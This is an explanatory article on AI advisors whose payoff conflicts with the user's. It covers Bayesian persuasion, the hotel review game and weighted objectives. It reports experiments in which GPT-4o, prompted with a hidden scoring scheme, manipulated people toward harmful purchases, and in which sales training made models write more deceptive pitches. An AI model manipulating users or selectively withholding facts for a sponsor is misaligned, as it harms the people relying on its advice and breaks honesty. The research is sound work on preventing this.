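# Designing an AI advisor that serves both its own payoff and the decision maker's

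## The advisor, the decision maker and the game they play

An AI advisor is a computer program that gives a person information or a recommendation and leaves the decision to them. For example, a travel site's chatbot suggests a flight, a shopping assistant compares two vacuum cleaners, and a system in a car proposes a speed. The *advisor* has the facts and selects what to disclose or recommend. The *decision maker* sees the advice, chooses, and bears the result. Economists usually call the two "sender" and "receiver", and were modeling such pairs by the early 1980s.

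The advisor often has a stake in the choice. The travel site earns more on some flights than on others. The car's manufacturer may want to save fuel while the driver wants to get home. This stake is the advisor's *own payoff*, and an advisor with a large enough stake has a reason to disclose whatever leads the decision maker to the option the advisor prefers.

### Where the advisor's payoff comes from

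An AI advisor's payoff is what the company behind it gains from the user's decision, most simply a commission. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models as flight-booking assistants whose operator earns an extra commission on tickets from certain airlines. The sponsored flights cost more, so recommending them benefits the operator at the user's expense. When the prompt encouraged sponsored flights without insisting on them, 18 of 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The conflict can also take subtler forms. An assistant can leave out a flaw in the sponsored product, or send the user to a paying partner for a problem it could solve itself.

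Advertising is the larger business. OpenAI introduced ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August, they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported over 100,000 advertisers, ads in 89 countries, and more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users.

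OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) sets out a principle of "answer independence", under which ads do not influence what ChatGPT tells the user and appear separately, with a label. A company that keeps to this principle earns its ad revenue from the space around the advice. Advice and advertising are harder to separate in a format that OpenAI began testing in September. *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes "Sponsored Agents", with which a user can start a conversation after clicking an ad. A business with something to sell sponsors the agent that gives the user information.

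### Why one side's gain need not be the other's loss

Advice is usually a *non-zero-sum* game, meaning that the advisor and the decision maker can both gain, or both lose, from the same move. In chess, by contrast, whatever one player wins, the other loses. *Designing an Automatic Agent for Repeated Language based Persuasion Games* (Raifer, Rotman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a website that recommends hotels. The site wants the customer to book, and the customer wants a good hotel. Both benefit if the customer books a good hotel, but only the site benefits if the hotel is bad. If the customer turns down a good hotel out of distrust, neither benefits.

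If the advisor and the decision maker had identical interests, the advisor could reveal everything and let the decision maker choose. The decision maker would do best to ignore the advice if their interests were directly opposed. Most commercial advice falls between these extremes. Raifer and colleagues point out that games of this kind have no optimal player of the sort a chess program can aim to be. How well a recommendation works depends on how the particular customer reacts to it, and judging whether it was good also requires deciding whose payoff to count.

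The overlap exists in business too. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a platform that sells both subscriptions and ads. It starts from the observation that a more capable assistant is worth more to everyone because it better understands what the user needs, which also helps it match ads. But if sponsorship steers a software comparison toward a product that fits the user less well, the same capability yields worse advice. Users may also grow wary and hold back details that the assistant needs. The paper cites a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants in which 27% said that ads would make them less willing to use personalisation. Stated intentions are weak evidence of what people will do, but they fit the point that a company can reduce its own payoff by losing its users' trust.

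### Cheap talk, commitment and selective facts

How much a decision maker should rely on advice depends on what ties it to the truth. Economists distinguish three arrangements, and the example of a travel agent who knows a hotel can illustrate all three.

The agent may just say "you'll love it". This is *cheap talk*: the agent loses nothing by sending the message and isn't bound by it, and nobody can check it. Cheap talk can still be informative when the agent's and the customer's interests overlap enough. But if the agent earns a fee on every booking and would praise any hotel in the same words, a customer who understands this learns nothing from the praise.

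Alternatively, the agent may have adopted in advance a rule it cannot depart from, such as recommending a hotel only if its average score is above 8. Economists call this *commitment*. In *Information Bargaining* (2025), the advisor chooses a disclosure rule before the facts of the case are settled, tells the decision maker the rule, and then follows it. The decision maker can use the rule to work out how likely the hotel is to be good given that the agent recommended it. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, so the theory is called *Bayesian persuasion*.

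The rule need not be honest in the everyday sense. It may recommend some poor hotels along with the good ones, as long as the recommendation is worth following on average. In Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's original 2011 model, the advisor can choose any procedure for producing evidence and commits fully to disclosing the outcome. Few real advisors are bound this tightly, but reputation can partly substitute for commitment. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) describes later models in which an advisor limited to cheap talk can, under some conditions, get at least approximately the same payoff if it has reason to protect its reputation.

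In the remaining arrangement, the advisor can show only *true but selective facts*. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) uses an older definition, in which a message is a set of possibilities that must include the real one. If the hotel's true average is 6.7, the advisor may say "somewhere between 6 and 10" but not "above 8". It cannot lie, but it can be vague or leave things out. The greater freedom of cheap talk does not always benefit the advisor. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. The same paper notes that every equilibrium with verifiable facts may be better for the advisor than every cheap-talk equilibrium, though in other cases the reverse holds.

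Actual advice can mix these arrangements. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies an advisor who publicly commits to one test and can then privately run others and reveal only the results that suit it. This freedom can hurt the advisor. If the decision maker is unsure enough about how many extra tests the advisor can run, and the advisor would be tempted to use them even after running the test that would be best under full commitment, then no equilibrium gives the advisor its full-commitment payoff.

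### The hotel game

Much of the experimental work on AI advisors of this kind builds on a game from *Predicting Decisions in Language Based Persuasion Games* (Apel, Erev and colleagues, 2020). The researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paired them anonymously. In each pair, one person played the expert, a travel agent, and the other played the customer. They kept the same roles and partner for ten rounds.

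Each round concerns a new hotel. The expert sees seven real reviews of it from Booking.com, each with the score that the guest gave, and picks one. The customer reads the text of that single review, without its score, and chooses between "hotel" and "stay at home". The computer then draws one of the seven scores at random, each with equal probability, and the payoffs follow:

- The expert earns 1 point if the customer takes the hotel and 0 if not.
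- The customer earns the drawn score minus 8 if she takes the hotel, and 0 if she stays at home.

Both players then see the choice, the drawn score and the payoffs, and move on to the next hotel. The points they collect raise their chance of a $1 bonus, so the stakes are small.

The second-worst of the ten hotels in the main data set, for example, has scores of 3.3, 3.3, 6.3, 7.9, 8.3, 8.3 and 9.2, with a mean of 6.66. A customer who accepts it loses 1.34 points on average, and 4.7 if the lowest score is drawn. If she accepts, the expert gets a point whichever score is drawn, and the expert is free to show her the review that came with the 9.2.

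That review is genuine, but the expert chooses which one to show and does not commit to a rule for choosing. The customer learns from her instructions that the expert earns a point whenever she accepts, but not that the expert picks the message from seven reviews. The instructions describe it only as "a verbal estimation of the hotel's quality". The prospect of further rounds restrains the expert. As Raifer and colleagues explain, an expert who always shows glowing reviews will probably do well at first and then lose the customer's trust, while one who always shows a typical review will lose bookings whenever that review is mediocre.

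The cost is set at 8, close to the ten hotels' average score of 8.01, so a customer who accepts all of them can expect to roughly break even, gaining 0.12 points over the whole game, while the expert collects 10. Six hotels have a mean above 8. A customer who could see the scores would accept only those six and expect 5.88 points, leaving the expert with 6. If she refuses every hotel, both get nothing. Across 408 pairs, the real customers accepted an average of 7.18 hotels.

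Apel and colleagues worked out an equilibrium for a simplified version, in which the expert chooses messages for all ten hotels at once and nobody learns from earlier rounds. The customer accepts whenever the message corresponds to a score above 8, and the expert sends such a message for each of the nine hotels that have one. A review scored 9.2 could then describe any of five hotels, whose means run from 6.66 to 9.54 and average about 8.46, so she still gains on average by accepting. The expert gets 9 points and the customer 3.95, about two thirds of what she could have had with full information. Actual players came closer to this pattern when the messages were texts than when they were scores alone.

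### A shop with 100 products

In the hotel game a sound decision can still end badly, because the drawn score is a matter of luck. An invented shop removes the luck and leaves the conflict. It sells 100 products, which a buyer considers one at a time:

- 30 are worth +1 to the buyer, after the price.
- 30 are worth −0.5.
- 40 are worth −2.

The buyer knows these proportions but cannot tell the products apart. The advisor can, and it earns 1 for every purchase, whatever the product.

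Without advice, the buyer knows only the average value of the products. Buying everything would bring 30 − 15 − 80 = −65, or −0.65 per product, so the buyer refuses each one and both sides get 0. This is the *no-advice baseline*, which any advisor has to improve on. If the advisor discloses the value of every product, the buyer takes the 30 good ones. If it recommends all 100 to a buyer who trusts it, the buyer takes them all.

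| Advice | Products bought | Advisor's payoff | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full disclosure | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Everything recommended, buyer trusts | 100 | 100 | −65 |

The game is not zero-sum, since the two payoffs add up to 0, 60 and 35 across the rows, and a zero-sum game would have the same total in each. Moving from full disclosure to recommending everything raises the advisor's payoff by 70 but lowers the buyer's by 95. The advisor's gain also depends on the buyer being mistaken about the advisor. A buyer who knew that the advisor recommends every product would learn nothing from a recommendation and refuse them all, which would return both payoffs to 0.

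Full disclosure gives both sides a higher payoff than the baseline, so a mutual gain is possible in this shop. But an advisor built to maximise its own payoff has no reason to settle for full disclosure if it meets trusting buyers. Can one build an advisor that reliably raises both payoffs? Apel and colleagues mentioned the "mutual benefits of both players" as one criterion for future automatic experts. Raifer and colleagues built an expert that pursued only its own payoff, and they called building one that balances both payoffs a major goal for later research.

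Anyone designing such an advisor has to settle several questions that the shop example takes for granted. The example gives the buyer's values as +1, −0.5 and −2, but a real advisor sees only clicks, purchases and perhaps a rating, so its designer has to decide which of these will stand in for the buyer's payoff. The designer also has to decide how to combine and weight the two payoffs, including whether it is acceptable to recommend one more product that earns the advisor 1 and is worth −0.5 to the buyer. Finally, the designer has to decide what to tell the buyer about the rule, since recommending everything earns the advisor 100 if the buyer trusts it but nothing if the buyer knows how it works.

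## What an advisor does when it is optimised only for its own payoff

The expert that Raifer and colleagues built for the hotel game plays by the same rules as the human experts did. It is designed only to sell as many of the ten hotels as it can, and the customer's gain is not a goal in itself.

### How the trained expert picks a review

The expert consists of a search algorithm and two models. One model predicts whether the customer will accept the current hotel after reading a given review. The other estimates how many more points the expert will collect before the game ends. Both are recurrent neural networks, which process the rounds in order. For each round they take in 42 yes-or-no features of the review, such as whether it praises the staff, along with statistics about the game so far. Raifer and colleagues trained both models on the 408 human games that Apel and colleagues had collected.

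The search algorithm is Monte Carlo tree search, a technique that had already proved itself in programs for the board game Go. It chooses a review in four steps:

1. The search starts from the current hotel and everything that has happened in the game. Each of the seven reviews is a possible move.
2. It tries out a review, uses the first model to simulate the customer's answer, and continues into later rounds.
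3. When it reaches a new position, it takes the second model's estimate as that position's starting value.
4. It repeats this for up to a minute and a half, concentrating on reviews that have done well but also trying neglected ones. The expert then sends the review with the best expected total.

The search has to look ahead because a glowing review of a bad hotel may earn the expert a point now and lose it several later. The expert uses the customer's payoff only to predict whether she will accept again. The game statistics include her average payoff so far and how often she accepted a hotel and lost, but her losses matter only if they make her refuse later hotels.

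On 101 games not seen in training, the first model predicted the customer's decision correctly 82.4% of the time, against 60% for random guesses weighted by how often people accept. The second model had a typical error of 1.11 points, slightly worse than the 1.08 from always predicting the average. The expert could therefore forecast the customer's next decision fairly well, but everything after it only roughly.

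### Results with simulated customers

Experiments with people are expensive, so Raifer and colleagues first tested the expert on six simulated customers, with 1,000 games for each. One was the expert's own prediction model, which now made the decisions. Four were copies of that model with the probability of accepting raised or lowered by 0.1 or 0.2. The sixth was a separate model that processed the reviews with BERT, an early language model from Google.

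The researchers compared the trained expert with simpler strategies, including these fixed rules:

| Strategy | Average payoff of the expert |
|---|---|
| Trained expert | 7.02 |
| Always show the highest-scoring review | 6.89 |
| Show a random review | 6.53 |
| Always show the median review | 6.45 |
| Show the best review of a good hotel and the worst of a bad one | 6.25 |

Raifer and colleagues treat the median review as the honest choice. By that measure, honesty lowered the expert's payoff by a little over half a hotel per game.

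The trained expert's lead over the highest-review rule was much smaller. The trained expert came first with four of the six customers, all of them versions of the model it used for planning. With the BERT-based customer, the highest-review rule sold 7.82 hotels and the trained expert sold 7.04, an early sign that the expert's advantage depended on facing the customer it had planned for.

The reviews the program chose averaged about 0.49 when each hotel's scores are put on a scale from 0 to 1, so its selections were not blatantly flattering. On the four hotels where Raifer and colleagues compared the two, human experts showed more flattering reviews than the program did. The program's skill lay more in choosing what the reviews were about. When a hotel's mean score was below 7.5, 92.5% of the reviews it sent praised the location and about half praised the metro connection, which was real but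 had little to do with how good the hotel was. For hotels with a mean above 8.5, the most common topic was good staff.

Customers tended to earn less under the strategies that earned the expert more. Across the strategies, the average payoffs of expert and customer had a correlation of −0.76, where −1 would be a perfect inverse linear relationship. Customers earned most from the median rule and from the rule that showed a bad hotel's worst review. The trained expert had the highest payoff of any expert, but its customers had one of the lowest customer payoffs. Because of this finding, the researchers called for later experts to "balance the payoffs of the two players" and, if possible, to maximise both.

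The correlation covers about a dozen strategies, none of which the researchers had designed to raise both payoffs. It is good evidence that an expert that pursues sales will tend to make them at the customer's expense. It can't show that every way of selling more hotels leaves the customer worse off, and the next experiment produced a counterexample.

### Results with people

Raifer and colleagues then recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to play the customer. The trained expert played against 100 of them and the highest-review rule against another 100, with the same hotels as in the simulations. This time the highest-review rule did better for both sides. It sold 8.03 hotels per game, compared with 7.44 for the trained expert, and its customers earned 2.21 points instead of 1.03.

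The researchers attribute this to the highest-review rule leading many more people to accept nearly every hotel. Half of its customers took nine or ten hotels, compared with 30 of the trained expert's customers. The two experts almost tied among customers who took at most eight, whom the researchers describe as considering the hotels more carefully. The last two rows of the table follow from the others by subtraction.

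| Customers | Strategy | Number of people | Expert's payoff | Customer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Trained expert | 100 | 7.44 | 1.03 |
| All | Highest review | 100 | 8.03 | 2.21 |
| Accepted at most 8 hotels | Trained expert | 70 | 6.51 | 0.70 |
| Accepted at most 8 hotels | Highest review | 50 | 6.60 | 0.72 |
| Accepted 9 or 10 hotels | Trained expert | 30 | 9.6 | 1.8 |
| Accepted 9 or 10 hotels | Highest review | 50 | 9.5 | 3.7 |

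The near-tie does not show that the choice of expert makes no difference to a careful customer. Which group a person falls into depends partly on the reviews the expert showed her, so the 70 and the 50 may be different kinds of people.

A customer can gain by accepting almost every hotel. The ten hotels in this test had an average score of 8.06, according to Apel and colleagues, and accepting one costs 8, so a customer who accepts all ten can expect to finish about 0.6 points ahead. She can do much better by rejecting only the hotel with no score above 8, which avoids the largest loss. Even that hotel's best review is probably lukewarm. In the equilibrium that Apel and colleagues worked out for the original hotels, the customer follows the same strategy and gains 3.95 points.

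The highest-review rule makes this hotel easier to spot because the expert always sends the best review it has, so a lukewarm one means there was nothing better to send. The trained expert often sent middling reviews of good hotels too, so a lukewarm review from it was a less reliable warning. This is an inference from how the two strategies work, and Raifer and colleagues did not test it. Chance may also explain part of the result, since the customer's payoff depends on randomly drawn scores and the researchers gave no margins of error for these averages.

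Although the expert was trained to maximise sales, it sold fewer hotels to real people than the highest-review rule, which needs no model of the customer. The rule also left customers better off, which is the reverse of the pattern in the simulations. But the rule takes no account of the customer's payoff, and the benefit to her came from the particular hotels on sale, so it is not a design for serving both sides.

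### Language models told to steer the user

Unlike the expert in the hotel game, who could only choose among seven texts written by other people, a language model can write its own text, argue with the user and make things up. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested what happens when such a model has an objective opposed to the user's. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, different written instructions rather than training it, and had 233 people talk to it.

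About half the participants considered purchases: a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothing shop. The others considered emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each case described an imaginary user's needs and gave four options, one good and three harmful. For purchases, the harmful options were a suspiciously cheap product with few or no reviews, one that exceeded the user's budget, and one with a subscription whose fees added up. Participants rated all four options, talked with the assistant for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

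A neutral version of the assistant was told to help the user. A manipulative version had a hidden scheme that gave it 100 points if the user came to favour a specific harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful ones, and none for the good one. A third version had the same scheme plus a list of eleven manipulation tactics from the psychological literature, such as flattery and false urgency.

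In the purchase cases, participants moved to a harmful option 61.4% of the time with the manipulative assistant and 28.3% with the neutral one. They moved toward the good option 5.3% of the time with the manipulative assistant and 31.7% with the neutral one. Harmful shifts were less common in the emotional cases but followed the same pattern, at 42.3% with the manipulative assistant and 12.8% with the neutral one. The list of tactics had no measurable additional effect, and Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause the harm.

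That conclusion goes slightly further than the design allows, because the manipulative assistant was also told to reason about the user's beliefs and emotions and to take account of the weak points in their personality. The experiment therefore measures how far an ordinary chatbot can move people when it has both an objective that conflicts with theirs and instructions that encourage it to exploit them. The points scheme is also harsher than most commercial incentives. A seller on commission sometimes earns it on the product that suits the buyer best, whereas this assistant earned nothing when the user chose well. The purchases were also hypothetical, so participants had no money at stake.

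### Language models trained to win sales

Companies are more likely to train a model on sales than to prompt it to manipulate. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied how such training affects a model instructed to be honest. They gave two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, descriptions of electronics from Amazon and asked for a one-paragraph pitch for each product "while staying true to the provided description".

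For each product, the model wrote competing pitches. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, then said which they would buy. El and Zou trained the model further on the pitch that the majority preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. Neither version rewarded or penalised accuracy.

After training, Llama's pitches beat those of the untrained model about 56% of the time. Qwen's hardly improved, winning between 50% and 51%. People also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 paired comparisons. This is a useful check because the simulated customers were odd; one had the biography of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

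El and Zou then had GPT-4o check pitches for new products for unfair or deceptive claims. The share that it flagged rose in every case:

| Model | Before training | Trained on preferred pitches | Also trained on comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |

In one example, the untrained model wrote a pitch for a watch case that made no claim about the material. After the model was trained on comments as well, it praised the case's "soft and flexible silicone", which the product description did not mention.

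The relative increases are as high as 57%, but they amount to between one and five extra pitches in every thousand. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different versions of Llama's training. In one version, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 5.7%; in the other, sales rose by 5.9% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. Llama's increase in deceptive marketing is also hard to distinguish from variation between repeated runs of the checker. A second set of simulated customers, described only by traits such as age and income, gives the finding some support, since flagged pitches became more common there too, with the largest rise from 2.44% to 3.58%.

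Qwen's result is more puzzling, because its share of deceptive pitches rose by about half while its sales barely moved. The false claims therefore can't have won it many customers. Training on sales may make a model less accurate even when inaccuracy brings no reward. Still, the great majority of pitches from both models passed the check. The experiment supports the modest claim that models do not fully follow an instruction to be truthful when training rewards only sales. It did not measure what buyers lost, because both pitches in each comparison described the same product.

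### What comes from the objective and what comes from trust

An advisor's objective affects which messages it sends, and the decision maker's trust affects how much those messages change the choice. The hotel simulations show roughly how much each matters to the advisor. Averaged over the six customers, the payoffs in the first table range from 6.25 to 7.02, a difference of less than one hotel. When Raifer and colleagues kept the trained expert and varied only the customer's readiness to accept, the expert's payoff ranged from 5.02 to 8.77. The comparison is inexact because they chose how far to vary that readiness, but a company that wants more sales clearly has reason to work on trust as well as on the message.

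In the test with people, the trained expert's objective, which rewarded every sale equally, affected which hotels sold. The expert outsold the highest-review rule on the four hotels with a mean score of 8 or less, where customers lose on average by accepting. The highest-review rule sold more of the other six, five of which had a review with a perfect 10 to show.

Trust, by contrast, can help or harm the customer depending on what is for sale. It helped in the hotel game because the average hotel was worth slightly more than it cost. If accepting had cost 8.5 instead of 8 and everyone had made the same choices, customers advised by the highest-review rule would have lost about 1.8 points each, and those advised by the trained expert about 2.7. In the shop with 100 products, most of which are bad, a buyer who trusts every recommendation loses 65.

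People also differ in how they respond to constant praise, and they can learn. In *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2023) collected 87,204 decisions from 245 people who played a version of the hotel game against rule-based experts, including a "greedy" one that always sent the best review. The researchers note that some customers may go on trusting such an expert while others learn to disregard it. Adding simulated customers to the training data improved predictions of people's decisions, but only if the simulated customers got better with practice. The players may have been unusually quick or persistent, since the data cover only those who beat all six experts they faced.

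In the games between people that Apel and colleagues recorded, experts exaggerated more as the rounds went on, and customers accepted somewhat less often. Customers could learn from the feedback after each round, so they may have accepted less often because they trusted the experts less or because they had become better at reading the reviews.

The participants in the manipulation experiment had no such feedback, since they learned which options were best only after the experiment ended. In the purchase cases, 86.8% of those who talked to the manipulative assistant called it helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one, and only 13.2% mentioned any sign that it was trying to influence them. The people who compared El and Zou's pitches could not inspect the products either. A selfish advisor has to protect its reputation only if users can find out how its advice turned out, and someone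 who buys an adequate fitness tracker may never learn that a better one was on the list.

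## Finding out whether both payoffs can rise together

The highest-review rule in the hotel game happened to serve both sides better than the trained expert did, but a designer can often calculate by hand whether both payoffs can rise before training a model. The calculation requires the possible facts and how common each is, what both sides get from each choice, and what the decision maker does without advice. The answer depends on the payoffs both sides start with and on whether anything binds the advisor to its disclosure rule.

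### The frontier in the shop

The invented shop sells 30 products worth +1 to the buyer, 30 worth −0.5 and 40 worth −2, and the advisor earns 1 per sale. Suppose first that the advisor commits to a rule for sending messages and the buyer knows the rule. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proves that replacing each message in any such rule with the action it leads to changes nobody's payoff. The designer therefore only needs to consider rules with two messages, "buy" and "don't buy". The buyer follows a "buy" message if the products that get it are worth at least 0 on average.

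The designer finds the best rules by adding products in order of how little the buyer loses on each sale:

1. Recommending only the 30 good products gives the advisor 30 and the buyer 30.
2. Each −0.5 product added brings the advisor 1 and costs the buyer 0.5. With all 30 of them included, the payoffs are 60 and 15.
3. Each −2 product added brings the advisor 1 and costs the buyer 2. After 7.5 of them the payoffs are 67.5 and 0. (The half means recommending one product with probability one half.) Beyond this point a recommendation is worth less than nothing, and the buyer stops following it.

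These three points and the straight lines between them form the *Pareto frontier*, where neither side can gain unless the other loses. Compared with silence, both sides gain everywhere along it except at the far end, where the buyer only breaks even. The sum of the two payoffs is highest at the middle point, where it reaches 75.

Whether both can gain therefore depends on the point from which they start:

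| Starting point | Advisor | Buyer | Can both gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 | Yes, for example at 60 and 15 |
| An advisor that makes mistakes | 39 | 12 | Yes, for example at 60 and 15 |
| Full disclosure | 30 | 30 | No |
| Everything recommended, buyer trusts | 100 | −65 | No |

The advisor in the second row recommends 25 of the good products, 10 of the −0.5 ones and, by mistake, 4 of the −2 ones. It falls short of the frontier, so both sides could gain. The last row lies beyond the frontier, which is possible only because the buyer is wrong about the rule. Any move from there to the frontier loses the advisor at least 32.5 sales, so a company in that position can't make both sides better off until its buyers realize their mistake.

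### What a selfish advisor leaves under commitment

A selfish advisor that can commit chooses the end of the frontier at 67.5 and 0. Kamenica and Gentzkow's best-known example has the same outcome. In it, a prosecutor gets 1 if the judge convicts, whether or not the defendant is guilty, and the judge gets 1 for a correct verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to run and must by law report the result in full.

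With no evidence the judge acquits everyone, and with a perfect investigation she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones, so the judge sees incriminating evidence in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for her to convict, even though she knows the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

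The judge is right about the 30% who are guilty and the 40% she acquits, so her expected payoff is 0.7, the same as if she had acquitted everyone. The evidence is informative and she uses it correctly, but the prosecutor has designed it so that only the prosecutor benefits.

The selfish shop advisor does the same thing. Every product it tells the buyer to refuse is of the worst kind, and the ones it recommends are worth exactly 0 on average. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this pattern is common and apply it to firms that offer free trials. The firm's best trial deters only customers for whom the product is certainly wrong. Everyone else is barely willing to buy, and the firm keeps all the surplus.

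Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, asked how much better a user can do when an AI advisor chooses the disclosure scheme that is best for itself. In their model, the user guesses the answers to *n* yes-or-no questions and gets a point for each correct guess. The advisor knows all the answers, commits to a scheme, and gets a point each time the user guesses "yes", whether or not the guess is correct. With a single question, the model is the same as the prosecutor and judge example.

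They prove that the user gets at most 3/2 of what she would have got without advice. The argument has three steps:

1. On any one fact, the two sides' points add up to at most 2 if the true answer is yes and at most 1 if it is no. The total is therefore at most *n* plus the expected number of true yeses, and each point the advisor secures lowers the most that the user can get.
2. The advisor can always secure a fair amount with a simple trick. It draws a second, imaginary set of facts from the same distribution and shows the user both sets without revealing which is real. Guessing "yes" wherever either set has a yes is then as good as anything else the user can do.
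3. The advisor's best scheme earns it at least as much as this trick. Putting the two steps together, the user's expected score can be at most halfway between her score without advice and a perfect score of *n*. She gets at least half the facts right without advice, so halfway is at most one and a half times that score.

The 3/2 ratio is an upper bound, and the user may gain much less. If the facts are independent, she gains nothing, because the advisor can use the prosecutor's strategy on each fact separately. Linked facts make this harder, since a message that obscures one fact may reveal something about another. The largest gain that Yachbes and Tardos report comes from an example with six linked facts, in which the user's expected score rises from 3.1 to 3.9, a ratio of about 1.26. They leave open where the maximum lies between 1.26 and 1.5.

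Full disclosure would give the user a perfect score, up to twice what she would score without advice. An advisor with a selfish objective can therefore withhold most of what it knows from her, even if she understands the scheme perfectly. Understanding the scheme protects her from doing worse than she would alone, but people who mistake a manipulative chatbot for a helpful one don't have that protection.

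### Tracing the frontier with weights

A designer who wants another point on the frontier can change what the advisor maximises. The simplest joint objective, though there are other formulas, is a weighted sum:

(1 − λ) × advisor's own payoff + λ × decision maker's payoff

Doval and Smolin (2023) proved in *Persuasion and Welfare* that maximising such weighted sums is enough to find the entire frontier. A set of payoffs lies on the frontier exactly when it results from solving a Kamenica and Gentzkow persuasion problem in which the designer maximises the weighted sum for some choice of weights.

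The payoffs in the theorem belong to different groups in a population, such as two types of customer, so applying it to an advisor and a buyer is an extension, but the core of the argument still holds. An advisor can commit to choosing between two rules at random, with any odds, so any weighted average of two attainable pairs of payoffs is also attainable. The set of attainable pairs is therefore convex, and through any point on its outer edge there is a straight line that touches the set without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the weights.

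In the shop, selling a product worth *v* to the buyer adds (1 − λ) + λ*v* to the joint objective:

- A +1 product adds 1, whatever the weight.
- A −0.5 product adds 1 − 1.5λ, which is positive if λ is below 2/3.
- A −2 product adds 1 − 3λ, which is positive if λ is below 1/3.

With commitment, the payoffs are therefore (67.5, 0) for a weight below 1/3, (60, 15) for a weight between 1/3 and 2/3, and (30, 30) for a weight above 2/3. At exactly 2/3, the advisor is indifferent among all points on the line from (30, 30) to (60, 15), so no weight makes a compromise such as (45, 22.5) its only best choice.

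Doval and Smolin find the same ambiguity in an online marketplace that tells a seller which of two types a customer probably belongs to before the seller sets a price. If the marketplace discloses nothing, the two types gain 0.6 and 0.2 on average. If it weights the first type's gain twice as heavily as the second's, one of its best policies raises these gains to 0.75 and 0.5. Other policies reach the same weighted sum with a different split, so a designer who cares about the split has to look at the two payoffs separately.

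Their paper also gives a test for mutual gains. Disclosure can make everyone better off than silence if and only if, at *every* choice of weights, some disclosure rule achieves a higher weighted sum than silence does. The shop example passes, because recommending the 30 good products gives a weighted sum of 30 at any weight, while silence gives 0. The same test works for starting points other than silence. If the advisor already discloses everything, the test fails at λ = 1, where only the buyer's payoff counts, because the buyer already gets 30 and no rule gives more. No change of rule can then make both better off.

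An advisor that can commit never raises its own payoff by caring about the buyer. At a weight of 0, it already picks the rule that earns it the most from a buyer who knows the rule, and any other weight gives it the same payoff or less. In the shop, the advisor's payoff drops from 67.5 to 60 and then to 30 as the weight rises. The buyer's payoff can't fall. Kamenica and Gentzkow caution that bringing two sides' preferences closer can make the best rule less informative, since it may take fewer facts to sway someone who already leans the advisor's way. But when the decision maker's preferences stay fixed and only the weight changes, a higher weight never leads a committed advisor to choose a rule that is worse for her.

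### Some concern pays for itself without commitment

Suppose now that the shop's advisor isn't bound by a disclosure rule. It decides whether to recommend each product by what best serves its objective at that moment. The buyer knows the objective and judges each recommendation on its own, without counting earlier ones.

If the weight is below 1/3, every sale adds to the advisor's objective, even of a −2 product. The advisor therefore recommends every product, so its recommendation carries no information and the buyer refuses to buy. More elaborate messages would not help. Since the average product is a bad buy, at least one message must leave the buyer unwilling to buy, and the advisor would never send that message if another one made the sale.

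Between 1/3 and 2/3, the advisor itself does better by not selling products worth −2, so it recommends only the other 60. These are worth 0.25 each on average, so the buyer has good reason to accept. Above 2/3, the advisor recommends only the 30 good ones.

| Weight λ on the buyer | Advisor and buyer, with commitment | Advisor and buyer, without commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | 67.5 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
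| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | 60 and 15 | 60 and 15 |
| Above 2/3 | 30 and 30 | 30 and 30 |

Raising the weight from 0 to 0.5 lifts the advisor's own payoff from 0 to 60 and the buyer's from 0 to 15, but a weight of 0.2 leaves both at 0. A company interested only in revenue would choose a weight such as 0.5 if it had to tell its buyers the weight and stick to it. Raising the weight past 2/3 lowers the advisor's payoff by 30 and raises the buyer's by 15. The payoffs jump abruptly because the shop has only three kinds of product. In a shop with a continuous range of values, they would change more smoothly at intermediate weights.

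The trial has no such middle range. Convicting an innocent defendant changes the prosecutor's weighted objective by (1 − λ) − λ, which is positive only when λ is below one half. If the prosecutor cannot commit, the judge learns nothing when λ is below one half and everything when it is above. In the latter case, the judge convicts 30% of defendants, up from none, and is always right.

The weight the advisor puts on the buyer's payoff benefits both sides only if the buyer knows about it. A company could announce a weight of 0.5, secretly run the advisor at 0, and sell all 100 products to anyone who believed the announcement. The company therefore still has to make a commitment, though to an objective instead of a disclosure rule. Buyers who doubt the announced weight may not respond as the table assumes.

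### A bias that shrinks with the weight

The shop's buyer can only accept or refuse. Other decisions are a matter of degree, such as how much insurance to buy, and an advisor may want the decision maker to choose somewhat more than is best for her. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of such advice, usually called the Crawford–Sobel model.

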